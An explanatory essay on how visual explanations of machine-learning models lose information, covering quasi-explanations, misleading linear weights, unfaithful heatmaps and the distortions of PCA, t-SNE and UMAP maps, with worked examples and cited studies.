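# Quasi-explanations: how pictures of machine-learning models lose information, and how to check them

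## What a quasi-explanation is and how a picture becomes one

A machine-learning model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Each case, such as a patient, is represented as a list of attributes, such as blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature. A widely used set of breast-cancer records from Wisconsin has nine attributes per case, and a small grey image of a handwritten digit has 784, one for each pixel. Mathematicians treat a case with n attributes as a point in n-dimensional space, but people can't see a space with more than three dimensions. To see what a model does, they therefore draw something simpler, such as a scatter of dots, a bundle of lines, a bar chart or a photograph with coloured patches. A visual explanation is any such picture that someone offers as an account of what a model does or why it gave a particular output.

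The reader of the picture is often a doctor or an engineer who did not help build the model but has to decide whether to rely on it. The picture may use terms that mean nothing in medicine or engineering, or it may be wrong about the model. These two faults are easy to confuse, partly because people have used "quasi-explanation" for both.

### Explained, explainable, quasi-explainable

Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, define their terms by the reaction of a domain expert, someone who knows the field the model is for. A model is explained if the expert accepts it based on both evidence that it is accurate enough and knowledge of the field beyond the data set. It is explainable if the expert understands it and could apply it to a new case, but does not yet accept it as consistent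 with existing knowledge in the field. It is quasi-explainable if the statements that explain it contain terms foreign to the field. Their examples of foreign terms are distances, weights and hidden layers.

A rule such as "if x₁ > 5 and x₂ < 7 and x₃ > 10, the case belongs to class 1" can be explainable without being explained. If the three attributes are medical measurements, a doctor can read the rule and check it by hand, but may still not know why it should hold. Kovalerchuk and colleagues compare it to Kepler's laws, which astronomers could use before anyone had a theory to explain them.

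They also give a shorter definition of explainable, which requires only that the model be expressed in domain terms, the quantities and concepts that experts in the field already use. The two definitions are not quite equivalent. A decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the attributes) may use only domain terms and still have hundreds of nodes, and according to the same survey, hardly anyone could follow a branch with fifty conditions. The requirement about vocabulary is the one that matters for quasi-explanations, and whether a model meets it depends on the reader. Tracing gradients backwards through a neural network to find which pixels moved its output is a good explanation for a computer scientist but means nothing to a radiologist.

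Their example with a photograph makes the same point. A network classifies the photograph as showing a boat. A heatmap, which colours each part of the input by its computed relevance to the output, highlights the pixels of the mast. The viewer thinks "of course, the mast", but the heatmap contains only pixels, so the viewer has to supply the concept of a mast. If the image is a medical scan instead, a radiologist who cannot match the highlighted pixels to a tumour or any other structure has no explanation.

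### Metres, decimetres and importance

Kovalerchuk and colleagues apply their test to the kind of model that textbooks usually call easy to interpret. A linear model multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. With two attributes it computes

F(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c

and puts the case in class 1 if F is above zero. Many people, and several automated modelling tools, read the weights as importance: if a is twice b, then x₁ matters twice as much as x₂.

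Let x₁ be the length of an object in decimetres and x₂ its weight in kilograms, and suppose that a = 1 and b = 3. Weight looks three times as important as length. Now suppose someone records the lengths in metres instead. Each length becomes a tenth of its old value, so a has to grow to 10 for the model to give the same answers. An object of 20 dm and 5 kg contributed 1·20 + 3·5 = 35 before, and contributes 10·2 + 3·5 = 35 now. Every prediction stays the same, but length now looks more than three times as important as weight. In a drawing, the tilt of the line that separates the classes changes from about 18 degrees to about 73, so a viewer who judges importance by the tilt reaches the opposite conclusion.

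The survey goes a little too far in concluding that a sum of unlike attributes can give a quasi-explanation at best, on the grounds that medicine has no such quantity as blood pressure plus temperature. A single weight in its natural units is often easy to interpret. Any labour economist would recognise the statement "One more year of schooling, with everything else held fixed, raises the predicted wage by so much." The problem is in comparing weights that have different units.

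The obvious reply is to standardise, that is, to measure each attribute in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely its values spread. The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, work through this in scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, with a model of wages fitted to 534 people from a 1985 survey. In a bar chart of the raw weights, union membership has the longest bar (−0.117) and a year of experience a much shorter one (0.035). But union membership can only go from 0 to 1, while experience runs from 0 to 55 years. After multiplication by the standard deviations, experience comes to roughly 0.43 and union membership to less than 0.05, and age, experience and education lead the chart. (The developers describe the raw weights as dollars per hour, but their code fits the logarithm of the wage, so that a year of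 schooling really multiplies the predicted wage by about 1.13. It is easy to get units wrong, even on a page about units.)

Standardising fully removes the flip between metres and decimetres, but it doesn't fix other problems. When the unit changes from decimetres to metres, the weight grows tenfold and the standard deviation shrinks to a tenth, so their product stays the same.

One problem is that the product now depends on which cases are in the sample. If we apply the same formula to a shipment in which every object is about two metres long, length becomes "unimportant", even though the model hasn't changed. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* calls this the Achilles' heel of the method, because it mixes the relationship between two variables with how much they vary in the sample. *The fallacy of employing standardized regression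 coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986) brought the same criticism to epidemiology.

Standardising does not help with correlated attributes, either. Older people tend to have more experience, and when the scikit-learn developers refitted the wage model on different parts of the data, the weight of age came out negative whenever the weight of experience was positive, and vice versa. A bar chart from a single fit shows only one of these outcomes. Dropping age from the model made the weight of experience much steadier. Standardising also makes the bars comparable by replacing a domain term, "per year of schooling", with "per standard deviation of schooling in this sample", which is hardly one.

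Kovalerchuk and colleagues prefer to have an expert set the scale by choosing what they call insensitivity units. Suppose the model's decision stays the same over a range of 10 m in length and 50 kg in weight. If the expert's units are 2 m and 5 kg, the range is 5 units of length and 10 of weight, so they count the model as more sensitive to length. If the unit of weight is 25 kg instead, the range is only 2 units of weight, and the model counts as more sensitive to weight. The ranking still depends on the choice of units, but an expert has now made that choice openly and can defend it.

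### Faithful, plausible, and in the right words

There is little doubt that a linear model's weights describe it, because the weights are the model. There is more room for doubt when the explanation is separate from the model, as with a heatmap, a sentence, or a simpler model fitted to a complicated model's outputs.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes out a reason for each decision and was trained on reasons written by people. The component learns to produce convincing reasons, but nothing guarantees that those reasons have any connection with the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method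 to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information by definition, and for some inputs it will not match what the model does. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

Whether an explanation is faithful and whether it uses domain terms are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

- Faithful, in domain terms: the path of one case through a decision tree. Kovalerchuk and colleagues follow the case (7, 2, 4, 1) through the tests x₃ < 5, x₂ > 0, x₄ < 5 and x₁ > 6 to its class. Those are the comparisons that the model makes, and if the attributes are clinical measurements a doctor can read every one of them.
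- Faithful, in foreign terms: the full list of weights of a linear model that adds up blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature. It leaves out nothing of the computation, and the total is a number without a meaning in medicine.
- Unfaithful, in domain terms: the sentence "the border of the lesion is irregular", if it comes from a text generator that learned from doctors' reports and has no access to what the image classifier computed.
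- Unfaithful, in foreign terms: a map of relevance scores from a method that returns the same map after someone has replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Such a method, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it with reference to experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, explains nothing about the model.

The survey defines "quasi-explanation" to cover both combinations with foreign terms, faithful and unfaithful. But it also uses the word in its wider sense, for an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. It warns that a decision tree fitted to a neural network's inputs and outputs may misrepresent the network on unfamiliar cases, and calls the result a quasi-explanation even though every term in the tree may be a domain term.

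Unfaithful domain terms are probably the worst of the four for a reader who has to act on the output. A doctor who sees foreign terms will at least be wary. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible reason, and assumes the prediction was based on that reason.

### Why an expert's approval does not settle the matter

The survey's definition of an explained model rests on an expert's acceptance, and near its end Kovalerchuk and colleagues offer a similar test for methods that explain neural networks. They say that the features a method marks as salient should match human expertise and intuition, and that a method that cannot achieve this has failed. This tests whether an explanation is plausible. If a network has learned to recognise a disease from an incidental feature of how the hospital took its scans, a faithful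 heatmap would highlight that feature. A radiologist would reject the heatmap, and the method would fail the test because it had correctly shown what the network uses.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They reject comparison with expert-made answers for much the same reason, since those answers record what a model should look at. Showing that people work better with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. They illustrate this with an imaginary heatmap over text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking maps and catch more of the model's errors, but the maps would always misinform them about the model's reasons.

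Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained two versions of one network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One version was also trained to make its heatmap change in the same way as the image when the image is flipped or cropped. Neither version saw the tumour outlines that radiologists had drawn. With the extra training goal, the hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the outline in 36.02% of cases, up from 27.24%, and the share of heat inside the outline rose from 11.17% to 18.01%, so a radiologist would presumably prefer the new maps.

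The tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. The new version scored better when the researchers restored pixels in order of heat (0.78 against 0.73), the old version scored better when they deleted pixels in that order (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better), and the two tied at 0.57 when they removed whole regions. The study shows that better agreement with radiologists was no guide to faithfulness. It does not show that faithfulness got worse, because these gaps are no larger than the variation between different splits of the patients, and the study has only one data set, one network, one heatmap method and one random seed. Earlier work on this data set had also found that a model can tell the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour, so a heatmap that stays within the outline could be less faithful than one that does not.

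A heatmap can also both agree with experts and be faithful to the model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests how much heatmaps for chest X-rays overlap the marked finding compared with control boxes placed elsewhere, how well they agree with radiologists' outlines, and how blanking out small patches of the image affects the model's output. Every tested model that handles both images and text failed at least one test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Judging whether the maps looked sensible would not have distinguished the two groups.

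Experts do not always approve of heatmaps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a model for a muscle disease, clinicians complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Of the seven clinicians, five fully distrusted the model and two leaned towards distrust. Their rejection is no evidence about faithfulness either, since a network that uses broad regions of the scan should get a broad heatmap. Trusting an unfaithful heatmap is a more worrying error than rejecting a faithful one, and *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) notes that even unfaithful heatmaps can raise users' confidence.

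### How lost, hidden and crowded marks lead to foreign terms

Kovalerchuk and colleagues state that loss of information, occlusion and clutter lead to quasi-explanations. They do not explain how, and the link is not obvious, because these are problems with a picture, while a quasi-explanation is defined by its vocabulary. We can work out the missing steps from their examples.

A picture loses information when two cases with different attribute values can produce the same drawing. A projection inevitably loses information this way because it draws each many-dimensional case as a single point in two or three dimensions. For example, when ultrasound records of breast lesions with 81 attributes each are drawn as dots on a plane, two coordinates must stand in for 81 values. Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest common method, makes each coordinate a weighted sum of all the attributes,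 so it adds unlike quantities, just as the linear model does. Another method, t-SNE, arranges the dots so that close neighbours tend to stay close, and its axes have no formula in terms of the attributes. So when a reader says "the malignant cases lie to the right", the word "right" doesn't correspond to anything a doctor measures, and the explanation now contains a foreign term.

A picture can lose information without becoming a quasi-explanation in the survey's sense. A plain scatter plot of two of the 81 attributes omits the other 79 and may be a poor picture of the model, but it is not a quasi-explanation because it uses only domain terms.

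Occlusion and clutter turn a picture into a quasi-explanation less directly. Occlusion means that some marks hide others. Clutter means that there are so many marks, or they cross so much, that a reader cannot pick out the pattern even where nothing is fully hidden. Both mainly affect lossless drawings, the kind Kovalerchuk and colleagues recommend. In these drawings, each case is a line that crosses one axis per attribute, and a reader can recover every value. The axes are domain terms, and a single case is easy to read. But when Kovalerchuk and colleagues draw all the Wisconsin breast-cancer cases together, the lines cover one another, and they admit that patterns become hard to find by eye.

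The reader then needs a summary of the overlapping lines. An average blood pressure for each class would keep the summary in medical terms, but the usual choices with many attributes are a projection or a classifier's score, which would not. In one example from the survey, two researchers avoided occlusion by drawing each breast-cancer case as a separate image and using a convolutional neural network to classify the images, with 97.22% accuracy. The lines no longer hide one another, but a network now classifies the images instead of a person reading them. The survey lists this type of network among its black boxes, so a doctor still can't see why a case counts as malignant.

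Hidden marks can also mislead without any foreign term. If the plotting program draws the benign cases last, they may cover malignant ones with similar values, so the reader sees a clear separation that does not exist. This is a quasi-explanation only in the wider sense.

No kind of picture avoids all of these problems. Kovalerchuk and colleagues grant that occlusion affects dots much less than lines, but pictures that use dots lose attributes.

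### Choosing a picture by what the reader needs to know

The need for an explanation that is true to a model's workings depends on how the model is used. Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out that software for reading laser-printed text hardly needs such an explanation as long as it reads accurately, but a healthcare model does. They also note that a physician and a staffing planner in the same hospital need different explanations.

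Some questions can't be answered by any picture of a model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even an accurate model with a faithful explanation does not show how the thing it predicts, such as a disease, works. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match what happened, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model, so a model may meet both standards while predicting outcomes in a way that has nothing to do with their causes. The picture can suggest a hypothesis about the disease, but someone then has to test it on patients or against established theory.

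| What the reader needs to know | Picture | What to distrust first |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases resemble one another | Scatter plot of a projection | Distances between dots, and any meaning given to the axes |
| Where the predicted class changes | Decision map, an image coloured by predicted class | Whether the inputs behind the pixels resemble real cases |
| What values a case has, and where the classes differ | Lines through one axis per attribute | Occlusion and clutter |
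| Which attributes the output depends on, and in what direction | Chart of feature importance or effects | Units, spread in the sample, attributes that move together |
| Which part of an image the output depends on | Heatmap | A convincing look |
| Which internal steps produced a language model's output | Graph of those steps | What the graph leaves out |
| How to reach the same decision by hand | Decision tree or set of rules | Length, and whether the rules are the model or only imitate it |

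## What is lost when many dimensions are drawn as points on a plane

Readers of a projection assume that dots close together represent similar cases, so a tight group looks like a type, such as a kind of tumour or cell. Whether that group reflects one in the data depends partly on how the projection places the dots. It also depends on a limit that no method can avoid, because a plane generally cannot preserve all the distances between points in many dimensions.

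### How the dots get their places

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts each attribute's average from its values. It then finds the direction along which the cases spread most, and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. A case's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the page. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* recommends such plots for spotting clusters and single cases with unusual values. Spread depends on units, as the weights of a linear model do, so *Methods to Determine and Analyze the Cellular Spatial Distribution*, an article on mapping cells in tumours, requires the data to be normalised first.

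A PCA plot projects the data onto a plane, which can shorten the distance between two cases but never lengthen it. Two cases that differ only at right angles to the plane land on the same spot, however different they are. Dots that are far apart therefore represent cases at least that far apart in the (normalised) data, but dots that are close together may also represent cases that are far apart.

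The method t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up on distances and tries to preserve neighbourhoods instead. Van der Maaten and Hinton published it in 2008. Let d(i,j) be the distance between cases i and j, computed from all their attributes, and g(i,j) the gap between their dots on the page. The method starts by turning the distances from case i into shares that add up to 1:

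p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every case k other than i. The width σᵢ controls how fast the share falls with distance. The method chooses each case's width so that the entropy of that case's shares equals log₂ of the perplexity, a number the user sets. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with a substantial share. If case i has three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σᵢ = 1, their shares are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the perplexity is about 1.7.

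The method then combines the two shares of each pair, with n for the number of cases, and computes a matching quantity for the dots:

p(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

q(i,j) = (1 + g(i,j)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + g(k,l)²)⁻¹

Here the sum runs over all pairs of different cases. Starting from some initial layout, the method moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch between p and q,

Σ p(i,j) · log( p(i,j) / q(i,j) )

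until no small move helps. The resulting layout need not be the best one. Neighbours drawn far apart add a lot to the mismatch, and strangers drawn close together add little.

The curve for q falls much more slowly with distance than the curve for p. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this slower curve because a plane can't hold all the moderately distant cases at their proper distances, a difficulty known as the crowding problem. This choice exaggerates the longer distances. If the layout could match the three shares in the example exactly, with the nearest dot at a distance of 1, the other two would have to be at 2.8 and 10.4, although the true distances are 2 and 3.

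The separate widths can also hide differences in density. A tight cluster gets small widths and a loose one gets large widths, so both can come out the same size on the page. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists lost variation in density among the known faults of such maps, along with nonexistent developmental paths and exaggerated differences between clusters. The arrangement of the clusters is also unreliable. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, suggest starting from a PCA layout, among other measures, to improve it.

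UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville published in 2018, also pulls neighbours together and pushes other cases apart. For each case, it keeps a fixed number of nearest neighbours, often 15. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from each neighbour's distance, then converts the result into a weight between 0 and 1 for the link to that neighbour. Unlike the shares in t-SNE, these weights do not have to add up to 1 over all pairs, so UMAP can adjust one link at a time against a few randomly chosen non-neighbours. This makes it fast on large data sets.

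### How much room a plane has

Suppose that m cases are all equally far from one another. Three such cases form an equilateral triangle, which fits in a plane. Four form a regular tetrahedron, which does not, and 100 need 99 dimensions. Suppose we then draw the m cases as dots on a plane, in any arrangement, and scale the drawing so that the smallest distance between two dots is 1. Let D be the largest distance.

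Put a disc of radius ½ around every dot. The discs do not overlap, because their centres are at least 1 apart, so together they cover an area of m·π/4. Any two points inside the discs are at most D + 1 apart. Of all flat shapes in which no two points are more than a length L apart, the circle of diameter L has the largest area, πL²/4 (this is the isodiametric inequality). So

m·π/4 ≤ π(D + 1)²/4, and therefore D ≥ √m − 1.

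With 100 cases, D is at least 9. Some pair of dots is at least nine times as far apart as another pair, though every distance in the data is the same. With 10,000 cases the factor is at least 99. (Anyone who would rather not rely on the isodiametric inequality can enclose everything in one large disc around a single dot. That gives half the bound, or 4.5 for 100 cases.)

The argument applies to every method, including any future algorithm. PCA does no better than other methods. The spread of 100 equidistant cases divides equally among 99 directions, so the best plane captures 2/99 of it, or about 2%. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compare PCA on such data to projecting in a random direction, and note that the plots show groups and outliers that aren't there.

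Real cases are rarely exactly equidistant, but they can come close in a table with many noisy attributes, because the differences in independent attributes average out. Chari and Pachter found over 2.5 million groups of three to eight roughly equidistant cells in data from mouse embryos, where each case is a cell and its attributes are the activity levels of its genes. When this data set and another were drawn as flat maps, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest within groups of cells rose to between 4 and 200 times its original value.

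Most of this stretching must come from the way the methods place a few cells among thousands of others, not from the shortage of room on the page. Eight equidistant cases can be drawn as a regular heptagon with one dot in the middle, and the largest distance between dots is then only about 2.25 times the smallest.

### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma and a wrong number

Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, whose survey supplied the definition of a quasi-explanation, rest their theoretical case against projections on a different result. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma concerns m points in a space with any number of dimensions. Choose an error ε between 0 and 1. If k is greater than 8 ln(m)/ε², there is a linear map f into k dimensions such that, for every pair of points u and v,

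(1 − ε)·‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)·‖u − v‖².

Kovalerchuk and colleagues conclude that keeping distance errors within about 30% takes over 1,900 dimensions for 10 arbitrary points and over 4,500 for 300.

These numbers do not fit an error of 30%. For 10 points the formula gives 1,842 dimensions at ε = 0.1, which means an error of about 5% in distance, because the lemma bounds squared distances. At ε = 0.3 it gives 205. If the 30% refers to plain distances, ε can be as large as 0.51, and 71 dimensions are enough. The figure for 300 points also matches ε = 0.1, where the formula gives 4,563. (A common variant of the lemma has 4 ln(m)/(ε²/2 − ε³/3) and gives 1,974 for 10 points at ε = 0.1, so the survey's "over 1900" may come from there.)

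The lemma guarantees only that k dimensions are enough, so treating k as a minimum is the more serious mistake. Any 10 points fit in 9 dimensions with no error, just as any 3 points fit in a plane, so 10 points don't need 1,900 dimensions.

Chari and Pachter make the same mistake when they write that preserving the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would require at least 1,842 dimensions. Their number happens to match the survey's because ln(10,000) is four times ln(10) and 0.2² is four times 0.1².

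A weaker version of the argument is sound. Larsen and Nelson proved in 2017 that some sets of points need a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of m, so the lemma cannot be improved by much for the worst cases. The survey also gives an informal reason that does not depend on the formula. A cube has 8 corners in 3 dimensions and 1,024 in 10, so a low-dimensional space has too few places near a point to hold all its neighbours. The packing argument quantifies that shortage and is the better one to cite for a picture on a page.

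### Neighbours instead of distances

Users of t-SNE or UMAP can accept these losses and reply that the maps are meant to preserve only neighbourhoods, not distances. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how many dimensions that takes. They represent the data as a graph whose edges join neighbours. A drawing preserves the graph if, for some radius r, all neighbours lie less than r apart and all other pairs lie at least α·r apart. At α = 1, a reader can recover every neighbour relation from the drawing. When α is below 1, some non-neighbours may lie closer together than some neighbours.

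Even seven cases can be impossible to draw correctly on a plane at α = 1. Suppose one case is the neighbour of six others, no two of which are neighbours of each other. Seen from the central dot, two of the six must be at most 60 degrees apart. Both are closer than r to the centre, so they are also closer than r to each other, and the drawing wrongly shows them as neighbours. A dot on a page can have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of one another, but with enough attributes there is no such limit. For example, the average of many equidistant cases is nearer to each of them than they are to each other.

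Snoeck and colleagues prove that nearly all graphs on n cases need a number of dimensions that grows with log n, even if α is well below 1. Their measure of dimension counts how many half-size balls it takes to cover a ball, and by that measure a plane has dimension 3. For 10,000 cases and α = 1, their formula gives a minimum of about 1.9. If every case has exactly 30 neighbours, their other formula gives about 1.6. Both are below 3, so neither bound rules out a faithful flat map of 10,000 cases. Their bound for exact recovery in ordinary Euclidean space is much higher. Nearly all graphs need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, which is about 666 for 10,000 cases.

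But "nearly all graphs" refers to graphs in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of cases are neighbours. In such a graph of 10,000 cases, a typical case has about 5,000 neighbours, and any two of them are no more likely to be neighbours of each other than any other pair. In real data they are more likely to be. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what fraction of neighbourhoods a plane can preserve, and suggest that an answer for real data sets would show how much to expect from a map.

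Some graphs have built-in clusters. If all members of a cluster are neighbours of each other and some overlap is acceptable, the minimum number of dimensions depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of cases, n. A few compact clusters may therefore fit on a page. If some pairs within a cluster are not neighbours, or if the drawing has to keep a margin between neighbours and non-neighbours, the minimum again grows with log n.

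### Identical maps from very different data

For t-SNE in particular, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that a map reveals almost nothing about how strongly the data are clustered. They measure clustering mainly with the silhouette score. For a case i, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

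S(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a data set is the average over all cases. It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means compact, distant clusters, and a value near 0 means hardly any separation.

Suppose there are two clusters, and any two cases are 1 apart if they share a cluster and 10 apart if they don't. The silhouette score is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9. Now suppose each case also has a private attribute, which is 70.4 (the square root of 4,950) for that case and zero for all the others. Every pair of cases then differs in two more attributes, and each adds 4,950 to their squared distance. The squared distances rise from 1 and 100 to 9,901 and 10,000. The distances are now about 99.5 and 100, so the silhouette score drops to about 0.005.

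The t-SNE map stays exactly the same. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term in the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The factor appears in the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The shares do not change, so neither does their entropy, and the method picks the same widths. If the dots start from the same positions, they end in the same positions. Multiplying all distances by a constant makes no difference either, because the widths scale in proportion.

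Theorem 3 of Bergam and colleagues generalizes this. For any data set, however it is divided into clusters of at least two cases each, and any factor between 0 and 1, there is a second data set that has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity but whose silhouette score is the original's multiplied by that factor. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 may therefore come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

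Bergam and colleagues tried this on a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells with 50 attributes each. They built an "impostor", a data set whose cells are all nearly the same distance apart. The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor are hard to tell apart. Running PCA before t-SNE, a common first step, removes the exact equality, but they still obtained similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores. UMAP also drew the same clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, though in different positions. This is roughly what one would expect, because UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour.

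The impostor keeps the order of the neighbours. If cell A is closer to B than to C in the real data, it is also closer to B in the impostor, but by a smaller margin. A biologist gets the same correct answer from both maps about which cells are most alike, but has no basis for concluding from the white space between two groups that they are sharply distinct. The most extreme impostors need many dimensions, up to one fewer than the number of cases. Fifty attributes are too few to make 2,638 cells nearly equidistant, although the thousands of gene measurements behind such a table might be enough.

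The same cancellation can be useful. A private attribute is an exaggerated form of noise, because it makes each case different from all the others and is unrelated to any cluster. If noise in hundreds of attributes adds about the same amount to every squared distance, t-SNE cancels that amount and brings out clusters that the raw distances nearly hide. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. A reader can't tell from the map alone whether t-SNE has recovered strong clusters from noise or made weak ones look strong.

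Theorem 5 concerns the opposite problem, in which similar data produce different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce for n cases, and any percentage, however small, there are two data sets, one for each map, whose squared distances agree to within that percentage. The proof uses the same shift, adding a constant large enough to make the data behind each map nearly equidistant. Two nearly equidistant data sets are nearly the same. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by no more than about 1%, and got strikingly different maps. UMAP was just as unstable on the same points. The theorem applies to data that are already close to equidistant, as many high-dimensional data sets are, and gives no reason to expect such instability where distances vary a lot.

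### One extra case, and cases that are far away

An average case can be the nearest neighbour of every other case, and Bergam and colleagues used this to hide clusters from t-SNE. They sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the map. t-SNE now assigned a large share of nearly every original point's neighbour weight to the new point, which left less for the other members of the original point's cluster. The PCA plot hardly changed. The attack also worked with 5,000 points.

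At a perplexity of 1, where only the nearest neighbour counts, adding one point can make it impossible to tell from a t-SNE map whether the data had clusters. Theorem 7 proves this for a data set without any clusters and one with a silhouette score of 0.42, which have exactly the same possible maps once the point is added. A single added point changed UMAP maps less, but several could still change the shape of the clusters considerably.

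Similar points could end up in a table of patients by accident if someone leaves in a record that averages or pools many samples. It's worth checking for such records before concluding from a shapeless map that the data have no clusters.

Cases far from everything else pose the opposite problem, because t-SNE barely shows how separate they are. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and the rest by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). By Theorem 9, this number cannot exceed about 3.27 in any finished t-SNE map with many cases, however remote the outlier is in the data. The discussion around the theorem gives 3.6, but the proof supports the lower figure. In practice, the value was rarely above 0.2.

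t-SNE can hide outliers because each case's shares of similarity to the others must add up to 1, even when that case is far from all of them. The method therefore gives it neighbours and draws it near them. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the legitimate ones, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones separate. UMAP also hid outliers, often deep inside a cluster, whereas t-SNE would leave them at the edge. PCA, the older and simpler method, is the better choice for finding unusual cases.

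Bergam and colleagues found the same contrast on a larger scale when they mapped 2,225 BBC articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. Adding 220 points designed to link different topics halved the map's silhouette score, but adding 1,100 remote outliers did not degrade the clusters at all.

### When the clusters are real

Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that if the data consist of round, well-separated clusters, t-SNE draws them as separate clusters. This does not contradict the impostor, because the proofs start from clusters in the data. Someone looking at a map has to infer the data's clusters from those on the page, and Theorem 3 shows that the map can't establish how strong those clusters are. A map without clusters doesn't prove much either. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real data sets that have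 clusters but do not meet the conditions of the proofs, and t-SNE failed to show the clusters even after reasonable tuning.

Biologists in particular have argued about this, because t-SNE and UMAP maps of single cells are a standard part of their papers. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that share nothing. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. The ranking of cell types by similarity also changed, with correlations of 0.4 or less between the flat maps and the full data.

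In one example, the choice of map would have changed a scientific conclusion. Two programs, MNN and Scanorama, merge measurements from different laboratories so that cells of the same kind mix. In the full data, the two had mixed pancreas cells to a similar degree. In the UMAP pictures, the cells looked well mixed after MNN and unmixed after Scanorama, so anyone who judged by the pictures would have preferred MNN for no good reason.

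Chari and Pachter wrote a program called Picasso to show how arbitrary the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP maps are. It forces any data into a chosen outline, such as an elephant. The elephant map preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as the t-SNE and UMAP maps did, or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected to the choice of measures, because both measure how well a map preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to do. They instead measured how often a dot's ten nearest neighbours on the page belong to the same cell type as the dot itself. For t-SNE and UMAP the figure was over 90% in all three data sets, and for PCA and the elephant it was under 62%. Every method kept fewer than 40% of the true nearest neighbours as neighbours on the page, but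 t-SNE and UMAP kept more than 15%, while PCA and the elephant kept less than 5%.

The two groups mostly agree on the facts. A cell on a t-SNE map loses most of its true neighbours, and other cells of the same type usually take their place. So the map is useful for seeing which types exist but not for studying individual cells. The elephant comparison is the weakest part of Chari and Pachter's case because their scores could not detect whether a map keeps cell types apart, which is most of what biologists want from it.

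Their findings do conflict on one point, the accuracy of predicting a cell's type from its neighbours on a flat map. Chari and Pachter report that it is lower than in more dimensions, while Lause and colleagues found it about the same as in the full gene data, or higher. The two studies used partly different data sets and different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10), which may explain the conflict.

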